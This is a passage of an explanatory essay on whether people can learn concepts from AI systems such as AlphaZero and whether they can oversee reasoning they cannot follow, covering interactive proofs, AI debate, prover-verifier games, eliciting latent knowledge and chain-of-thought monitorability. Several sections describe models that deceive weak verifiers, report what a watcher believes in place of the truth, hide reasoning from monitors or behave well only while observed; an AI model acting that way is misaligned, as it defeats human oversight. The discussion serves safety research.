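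To find out whether a concept was teachable, the researchers collected other positions where the same direction separated the chosen continuation from a worse one. For a student that could play chess but didn't know the concept, they used a version of AlphaZero from earlier in its training that agreed with the final version about the best move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students improved faster with these positions than with random ones from AlphaZero's games.

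To find out whether a concept was new, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through the network. In one late layer, the activations from AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent directions, and those from the human games had 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if, for every number of directions they tried, they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's directions than from the same number of human ones.

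Choosing a student that didn't already know the concept eliminated 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty test removed 27.1% of those that remained after the teachability stage. The first figure therefore doesn't measure how many of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable, which we don't know. The students were also versions of AlphaZero, so their success is weak evidence about what people can learn. And a concept may be missing from human games because players considered it and rejected it.

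All four grandmasters had held world championship titles. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
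| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, apparently by counting one extra puzzle out of 16.)

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because any 13 whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11, as the table implies, have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be real, but it is less certain than Schut and colleagues suggest.

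The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this experienced already look for such moves. They compared their AI students with ones trained on random positions, and a similar comparison for the grandmasters would have helped test this possibility. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

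In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, to provoke Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still be better. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would leave White lost. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept and two of the next four.

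Strong players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. The way AlphaZero combines these ideas, and the positions in which it does so, seem to be new. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common. So the grandmaster may have learned to recognise something that nobody can yet define, as people often do when they learn from examples. This is good evidence for concepts that people hadn't discovered but can at least partly learn, though the experiment couldn't have found concepts that no human can understand.

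### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had longer to learn from machines. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human players had improved since the match.

Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how tense professional games are. They call a position tense if many groups of stones and contested areas depend strongly on each other, so that one move can affect several at once. To measure this, they used a Go program to estimate who would end up controlling each point on the board, then added a stone at random and recorded which estimates changed together. Professionals since 2016 have played tenser games than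 those of 2000–2015, with tension close to that of games by the AI program Leela Zero.

But the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory, and peaked in 2016–2019. Cerioli and colleagues point out that earlier Go programs were improving by 2008, but the timing alone doesn't prove that players learned from them. Greater tension isn't always a sign of skill either, since beginners' games are tense because they leave many local fights unresolved. Professionals still make more mistakes as the fights accumulate, while the error rates of some AI programs seem to stay low. Professionals may have learned to enter the kinds of position that AI programs play without learning to handle them as well as the programs do.

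### Do different models represent the world alike?

If all capable minds that learned about the same world formed much the same concepts, AI systems would probably have few that people lack. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed something similar for AI in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They argued that as models improve, their internal representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model learns from text and another from images. The name refers to Plato's view that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms.

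Activations from two models are hard to compare directly, because one model may use more numbers than the other. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each model represented as similar. They took 1,024 pictures with captions, and gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly to that picture, and the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly to that caption. The score is the proportion of those ten pictures whose captions were also among the ten captions, averaged over all the pairs. They found that better language models had higher scores when compared with vision models.

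Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with more data. With 1,024 pairs, one vision model and one language model scored 0.135, meaning that an average of 1.35 neighbours out of ten matched, compared with about 0.1 out of ten by chance. With 15 million pairs to draw neighbours from, the score fell to 0.008, which is still far above chance but means that less than one neighbour in a hundred matched. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

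A picture of a car illustrates the reason. In a small collection, both models may choose the only other car. In a large one, the vision model may choose a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make of car. Both choices are sensible, but they don't match. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that on reasoning tests, recent models didn't continue the trend towards greater agreement with vision models.

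Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem, which is that some similarity scores rise with a model's size even if the models have nothing in common. A model with more layers also gives researchers more chances to find a pair of layers that happen to match. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the pictures, and measured how much similarity remained by chance. The correction reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85.

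Gröger and colleagues infer that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. Koepke and colleagues reply that agreement on ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also coarse, because ten is about 1% of the collection. When they kept the number of neighbours at 1% as the collection grew, the agreement was stable.

Some similarity may also come from the way people build the models. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models before and after training and found that training made them less alike, with the overall similarity score falling from 0.864 to 0.612. The trained models were most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

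*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) still calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but admits that there is no consensus about what models are converging on. The disagreement is partly about what "alike" means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the studies reach different conclusions because their measures require different kinds of agreement. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and says that we can't judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify which differences between representations they will ignore. On the present evidence, it seems safe to say that models trained on text and images share broad categories, but not that they are approaching a single representation.

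### Are models becoming more like people?

Models could agree with each other and still differ from us. Most of them learn from text and photographs that people made, so a resemblance to human concepts might come from that data rather than from the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that similar activations don't guarantee that two models represent the same thing. Ice cream sales and sea temperature rise and fall together, for example, but a record of one isn't a record of the other.

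Direct comparisons with people give mixed results. According to *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026), vision models become more like each other and more like the human visual cortex as they get better at recognising objects. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) found that the match to the part of the primate brain that recognises objects improves with accuracy only up to a point. Among the most accurate models, the match gets worse as accuracy rises. One 2023 model that outperformed people matched this part of the brain no better than a 2019 model.

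How closely a model's judgements of similarity match people's seems to depend on what it learns to do as well as how good it is. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), models that had learned only very broad categories came closest to people's judgements of which objects are similar. *ExpertLens* (2025) reports that language models generally agree with human judgements of similarity. A model with 1 billion parameters agreed more than one with 70 million, and at least as much as one with 12 billion.

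None of these comparisons can rule out that an AI system has a few concepts people lack. AlphaZero shares many chess concepts with people but still finds plans that grandmasters miss. Two minds could agree about nearly everything in a large collection of photographs but differ on the few ideas that matter most for a difficult problem.

### Concepts that resist translation

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing words for concepts that people and machines don't share. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). They added a new word to a small language model and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until using the word in a request produced the intended kind of answer, such as a single sentence. Then they asked the model what the word meant, replaced the word with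 the model's description, and measured how much of the intended change in behaviour the description caused. Averaged over seven concepts, the new words produced 92% of the change and the longer descriptions produced 83%.

One synonym the model gave for its single-sentence word was "lack", which seems wrong to an English speaker. But when the researchers asked the same model for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. With a different model, the median fell from 37 sentences to four. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, but the concept it expresses, brevity, is familiar to people. People had chosen all seven concepts in advance, so the good descriptions don't show that a model could explain a concept people had never had.

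Chess provides a more suggestive case. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) examined a network that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead through possible moves. A detector could identify human concepts with 80–85% accuracy in the network's early layers, but only 50–65% in its deep ones. The deep layers might contain concepts people lack, or they might store familiar ones in a form that the detector missed. They might also contain patterns that work only in ordinary chess, since the network's play falls to nearly amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns.

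Language models are also poor at explaining the moves of chess programs. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) showed models positions that followed a program's best move and positions that followed a weaker one. The models had to write rules that were true only of the better positions. Press and Golubev tested the rules on new positions, including near misses in which the player had started well and then lost the advantage. A rule's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three kinds of position, so a rule true of every position would score zero.

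Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1%. One of its rules checked only whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5. Press and Golubev then had each model build a stock of general rules, tested on 200,000 positions, and choose from those. Fable 5's score rose to 29.6%. Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods and preferred the new method's in 59.9% of their 232 choices, though the margin of error includes 50%.

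Most of the general rules used familiar ideas, such as having more material or keeping both bishops. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best rule that any of eight models had selected for each position, the average score was 66%. Picking rules this way inflates the score, but the result suggests that many of the moves had a better explanation in human terms than the one a model gave. The study doesn't test whether the chess program itself uses such ideas. The program evaluates millions of positions a second, so some of its moves may be justified only by extensive calculation that no concept summarises.

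There is some evidence that people can learn new concepts from AI systems, but no clear example of a concept they can't learn. Showing that a concept is unlearnable is harder than showing that it is learnable. If a few grandmasters learn a concept and use it to solve new puzzles, that shows it is learnable, but if they fail, it might only mean that they needed more time or better teaching. Better evidence of unlearnability would be a concept that reliably improved other AI systems but never helped people, even after years of study and many attempts to explain it.

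## Can people oversee reasoning they cannot follow?

Even if people could learn every concept an AI system uses, they might have to decide whether to act on its advice years before they finished learning. That is a problem for oversight, which means people's ability to judge what an AI system does and why, and to correct it. The worry about superintelligence goes like this:

1. A superintelligence will often reason in ways that people can't follow.
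2. People can oversee only what they can follow.
3. So people won't be able to oversee much of what a superintelligence does.

The first premise doesn't depend on cognitive closure. If an argument takes eight years to read, as the first proof of the Riemann hypothesis would, nobody can follow it within a week. Some developers, including OpenAI's chief scientist, already describe their own systems as an intellect that people don't fully understand (Pachocki, 2026). *An Alien Mind*, where Pachocki gives this description, also recounts a night in 2023 when early results convinced two OpenAI researchers that they would live to see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves".

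The second premise sounds like common sense, but as it stands it is false.

### Checking a product without multiplying

Suppose someone gives you two square grids of numbers, A and B, and claims that their product is C.

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 51
```

To find an entry of the product, you multiply the numbers in a row of A by the matching numbers in a column of B and add the results. The bottom-right entry should be 3 × 6 + 4 × 8 = 50, so this C is wrong. For a large grid, finding the mistake this way means redoing the whole multiplication.

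In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quicker test. The checker tosses a coin for each column to get a random list r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and checks whether the answer equals C times r. In this case there are four possible lists.

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Yes |
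| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Yes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | No |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | No |

The wrong answer passes the check half the time, and no wrong answer can pass more often. Suppose an entry of C is wrong, and the coins for every column except that entry's have already been tossed. Changing the last coin from 0 to 1 changes the two sides by different amounts in the row with the wrong entry. The two sides therefore can't match for both 0 and 1, so at least one of the two outcomes exposes the mistake.

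If you repeat the test 20 times with new coin flips, a wrong answer passes every time with probability at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The usual way of multiplying two grids with 10,000 rows takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take two billion. Whoever supplies C must not be able to predict the flips. If they knew you would choose (1, 0), they could give you this wrong answer and it would pass.

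You would be entitled to the same confidence in C even if they had found it by a method that no human could understand.

### Weak checkers and strong provers

Computer scientists have shown that a similar approach works for much harder problems. In an interactive proof, a checker with limited time questions a prover of unlimited ability, who may be lying.

Suppose the prover claims that the total of 2x + y + 3xy over every way of setting x and y to 0 or 1 is 11. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the true total is 9. The checker asks for the total over y alone, as a formula in x. The true formula is 7x + 1. Its values at 0 and 1 are 1 and 8, which add up to 9, so sending it would expose the lie. The prover has to send a different formula, such as 7x + 2, whose values add up to 11.

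The checker now picks a random number for x, say 5. The prover's formula gives 37. With x = 5, the original expression is 10 when y = 0 and 26 when y = 1, for a total of 36, so the prover lied. The false formula and the correct one are different straight lines, which meet at most once, so if the checker picks x at random from a million numbers, the lie has at most a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected.

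With two variables, the checker could have added up the four values directly. With 300 variables there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But the checker can handle the variables one at a time, asking for a new formula and choosing a new random number in each round. After 300 rounds, the checker has to calculate only one value of the original expression. If no variable is multiplied by itself, every formula describes a straight line, and the chance that a lie goes undetected through all 300 rounds is at most 3 in 10,000.

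Questions in logic can be turned into sums like this by writing 1 for "true", 0 for "false" and multiplication for "and". In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems whose answers a fast checker can verify by questioning an untrusted prover. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out who wins a board game with a limited number of turns if both sides play perfectly.

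The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and others proved in 1992, shows that someone who has a formal proof can rewrite it, without making it enormously longer, so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen symbols. The number of symbols doesn't depend on the proof's length. A correct proof always passes, but if the statement has no proof of the original length, any text offered as a proof fails at least half the time.

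Checking a few random lines doesn't work for ordinary proofs. If one line in 17 million is wrong, someone who reads 20 random lines has about a 1 in 850,000 chance of seeing it. The new format spreads the effect of any mistake through the whole text, much as one wrong entry in C prevents a match for half the random lists.

These theorems show that a checker can be far weaker than the prover and still catch almost every false claim, without learning why a true claim is true. Lean's kernel gives a similar guarantee, but with more work, because it checks every step. Even a superintelligent prover would have limits. In the 300-variable example, an honest prover would need to know the total, and no physical machine could add up that many values without a shortcut.

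### "This plan is safe"

All these cases involve an exact statement to check. For example, the numbers in A and B determine their product. But no exact statement captures what "this plan is safe" means.

Suppose an AI system proposes a new schedule for a hospital's operating theatres. A program can confirm that no surgeon is booked in two places at once and that the average waiting time falls. But the schedule might shorten the average wait by putting quick operations first and the sickest patients last. People could add a rule against that, but the schedule might have other faults they hadn't thought to check for. They would also have to predict how staff and patients would respond, which they can't deduce from axioms.

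Mathematicians face a mild version of this problem when they check whether a Lean statement expresses what they meant. For a hospital plan, let alone an economic one, writing the right statement may be the hardest part.

So the second premise is false if overseeing something only means checking whether an answer to an exact question is right. It is more plausible for questions that people can answer only by judgement. Researchers have tried to extend the idea of a weak checker to those questions.

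### Two AI systems and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue against each other. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which system said the most useful true things, and only one can win. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

In one example, two debaters advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every place in the world, because the debaters have a reason to bring up whatever matters most.

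For a mathematical example, suppose Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are really 25. She then has to say how many are below 50 and how many are above. The true numbers are 15 and 10, so at least one of hers is wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice has to divide that half in the same way, and so on until she is defending a claim about a single number, perhaps that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that 91 = 7 × 13. Each step halves the range, so a debate about the primes below 2³⁰⁰ would take about 300 steps.

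Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only do quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE. Interactive proofs can settle the same class of problems, but in a debate the judge catches lies with the help of a second expert instead of random numbers. Irving and colleagues describe their result as an analogy, since people aren't algorithms and real debaters don't play perfectly.

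Their only experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see six points from each picture. When the points were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits correctly. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the points, it sided with the honest one for 88.9% of the pictures. This is encouraging, but neither side could lie about the points, whereas nearly every statement in an argument about a hospital could be false or misleading.

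Debate has had mixed results with human judges. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes one earlier study in which debate didn't make judges with little time more accurate, and another in which it helped more than a single adviser who might be lying. In most of these studies, the questions were about a story that only the debaters could read, so they could prove a point by quoting it. A superintelligence's advantage would instead be better thinking, and it may have no text to quote as proof.

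Irving and colleagues also considered judges who don't have the concepts the debaters are using. Someone who knows no category theory can still see that if the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, and there is only one forgetful functor and only one left adjoint, then there is only one free functor. They can follow the inference because it is valid whatever the words mean. It is much less clear what a judge should do when the debaters rely on an unfamiliar concept that nobody can state precisely. A debater would first have to convince the judge that the concept was sound, and Irving and colleagues accept that this might be impossible.

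### A mistake neither side can find

In the debate about primes, Bob needs to know which half Alice is lying about. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so he does know. In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes described what can go wrong without that assumption.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating whether x is prime, where x is a 1,000-digit product of two large primes. Alice says it is. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't, without finding its factors, so both debaters know she is wrong. To defend her claim, Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to √x into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor of x. She is wrong about exactly one range, but Bob would have to find a factor to say which, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one that has no factor, and Alice will win.

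In this case the judge could run the same quick test, but the example is meant to stand for questions where only the debaters can tell that something is wrong. Arguments like this have appeared in experiments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computing. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could check, which gives up much of the advantage of a short debate.

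In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice still divides her argument into smaller claims, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true, rather than find the mistake. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and her reward depends on how far off he was in that direction.

In the example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true. Suppose a single bet settles the debate, and Alice bets that one of his estimates is too high. Nine times out of ten, the claim is true and she loses 0.1. One time in ten, it is false and she gains 0.9. On average she gains nothing, so her argument no longer helps her. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved more generally that an honest Bob can hold his own against a dishonest Alice with not much more computing power than she uses,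 as long as she makes only a few claims at a time.

Bob can also doubt all of an honest Alice's claims, so she can be sure of winning only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its parts make little difference to the conclusion. If 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, serious mistakes in any 99 of them wouldn't reverse the majority. But if each step in a 1,000-step proof has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is only about 37%. When every step is essential, the theorem doesn't guarantee that debate takes less work than checking the whole argument. This matters less in mathematics, where Lean can check the proof, than for long arguments about the world.

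If Alice can't find a stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it this way because the judge can't tell true unstable arguments from false ones. But this means the method might reject some of a superintelligence's best advice.

The paper's first version defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three of its authors found the problem and corrected the definition. The corrected theorem still treats people's answers to the final, simplest questions as the truth, so a debate will give the wrong result if people are consistently wrong about those.

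### Writing for a weaker reader

Another approach is to train AI systems to write solutions that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding a language model only for correct answers to school maths problems made its solutions harder for people to evaluate. They then trained it together with a much smaller model, the verifier, which had to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Half the time the large model had to write a correct solution that the verifier would accept, and the other half an incorrect one that would fool it.

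As the training went on, people with limited time got better at judging the large model's honest solutions, even though no person had taken part in the training game. But the training also made the model's dishonest solutions more convincing, and people got worse at spotting them. The honest solutions were also correct less often than those of a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

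*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid the legibility tax, the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to make its solutions easier to check. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check. The solver doesn't change, so its accuracy doesn't fall. The experiments haven't yet measured how much this helps human readers.

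Kirchner and colleagues trained their models on problems with known answers, but people most need oversight when they don't know the answers. Their method also doesn't check how the model reached its solution. This hardly matters for a sum, because whether the solution is correct doesn't depend on how the model found it. It matters more when people want to know why a system recommended a plan, since a translator could write a convincing justification unrelated to the real reason.

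### What the system knows

People could oversee an AI system without following its reasoning if they could get it to tell them when it knows its plan would hurt people. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting a system to tell people what it knows "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. People train an extra part of the system, called the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" using the system's internal knowledge.

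The reporter might learn to translate what the system knows into plain English, or it might learn to work out what a person watching the camera would believe and report that instead.

| Situation | Translator | Imitator of human beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there, and the camera shows it | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it, and the camera shows an empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and puts a photograph in front of the camera | "No" | "Yes" |

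People can mark the reporter's answers only when they know what happened, as in the first two rows. Both reporters get full marks there, so the training doesn't favour the translator. In the third row, where people need help, the imitator's answer matches what they already believe.

Even if training favors simpler solutions, it might not find the translator. If the system's concepts are very different from ours, translating them could be more complicated than imitating a person. The system might not even contain anything that corresponds neatly to "the diamond is still there". Christiano, Cotra and Xu went through a series of proposed solutions and described a situation in which each would fail. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so one that failed their test might still work on real systems.

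Some relevant evidence comes from models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) tested whether monitors could tell when a model had relied on a hint in a question, such as a leaked answer. Success depended more on the type of question and on access to the model's internal workings than on whether the model had written out its reasoning. This suggests that people may still have some ability to oversee models that don't reason in words. But Ferreira and colleagues knew what to look for because they had planted the hints themselves, and nobody has that knowledge in the case of the vault.

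### Only reasoning that people can read

One response is to restrict AI systems to reasoning that people can read. Many current models write out their intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that these written steps give people an unusual chance to notice when a system intends to misbehave. They also warned that this chance might not last, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it.

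In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better pretraining and concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

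Developers may be able to slow this down. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that made models' written reasoning a better guide to what they would do. The method worked on ordinary models and on models whose reasoning had become less informative. Winter argues in *Suspicious Minds* (*Lawfare*, 2026) that developers shouldn't make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it.

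It may be hard to hold companies to this. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper, which Constantin says asked developers to report such changes. A developer that insisted on readable reasoning might also lose customers to one that didn't, unless the rule applied to all developers.

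Reasoning can also be too long for a person to read, even if every sentence is clear. Someone who had to approve a 250,000-page argument would need help from another AI system.

### Accepting results without understanding them

A second response is to accept results that pass a good check, whether or not anyone understands them. Mathematicians did this with the Kepler conjecture, when proof assistants verified a proof that human referees had been unable to check completely. Engineers could do the same for software if they could state exactly what it must do.

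People also trust systems with a good track record. Passengers don't follow a self-driving car's calculations, but they can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers. Unlike Freivalds' test, this evidence is empirical, and it is reliable only to the extent that new cases resemble past ones. Self-driving cars make millions of similar journeys. If a superintelligence recommends a new constitution, or a design for its own successor, there may be no similar cases to count, and the first mistake could be very hard to undo. A system could also behave well while people were collecting the statistics and differently afterwards.

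### Keeping some decisions with people

A third response is for people to keep making certain decisions themselves, even if an AI system would make better ones. In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly disagreed about this.

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. The article also collected past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal. In February he said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical" cases. In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he also said there would be many cases where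 people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Supporters of handing over some decisions thought that once AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing it control would be irrational, or even unethical. They gave the example of self-driving cars, arguing that once these are statistically safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less or not at all. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI. Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that expecting such a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

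Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Mills had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they were building. Axios, which had published the article, stood by it.

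OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" earlier that month. Castro points out that this is close to Amodei's stated position. Both companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and both leaders say people should stay in control. They seem to disagree less about the principle than their rhetoric suggests, though neither has said exactly how much control people should keep.

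Amodei's distinction between completing a task and governing is useful because it partly matches the difference between questions that can be stated exactly and questions that can't. For many tasks, people can say in advance what would count as success. Governing includes deciding what should count as success, so there is no prior standard to check the answer against. But the line is hard to draw in practice, because a system that only completes tasks might still shape policy if officials couldn't judge its work and always followed its recommendations.

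The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears something like this. He imagines that within 20 years people might no longer understand finance, politics or science, even though no machine had formally taken power. They would still sign laws and approve budgets, but without knowing what they were agreeing to.

A right to refuse is still useful when people can't follow the reasoning, because they can reject a plan without understanding it. Amodei thinks, for example, that they should be ready to slow down or stop if AI is used to build its own successors without adequate human supervision. But if people refused every plan they couldn't follow, they would lose most of what a superintelligence could offer. To approve some plans and refuse others for good reasons, they would need checks they could trust or advisers whose reasoning they could follow.
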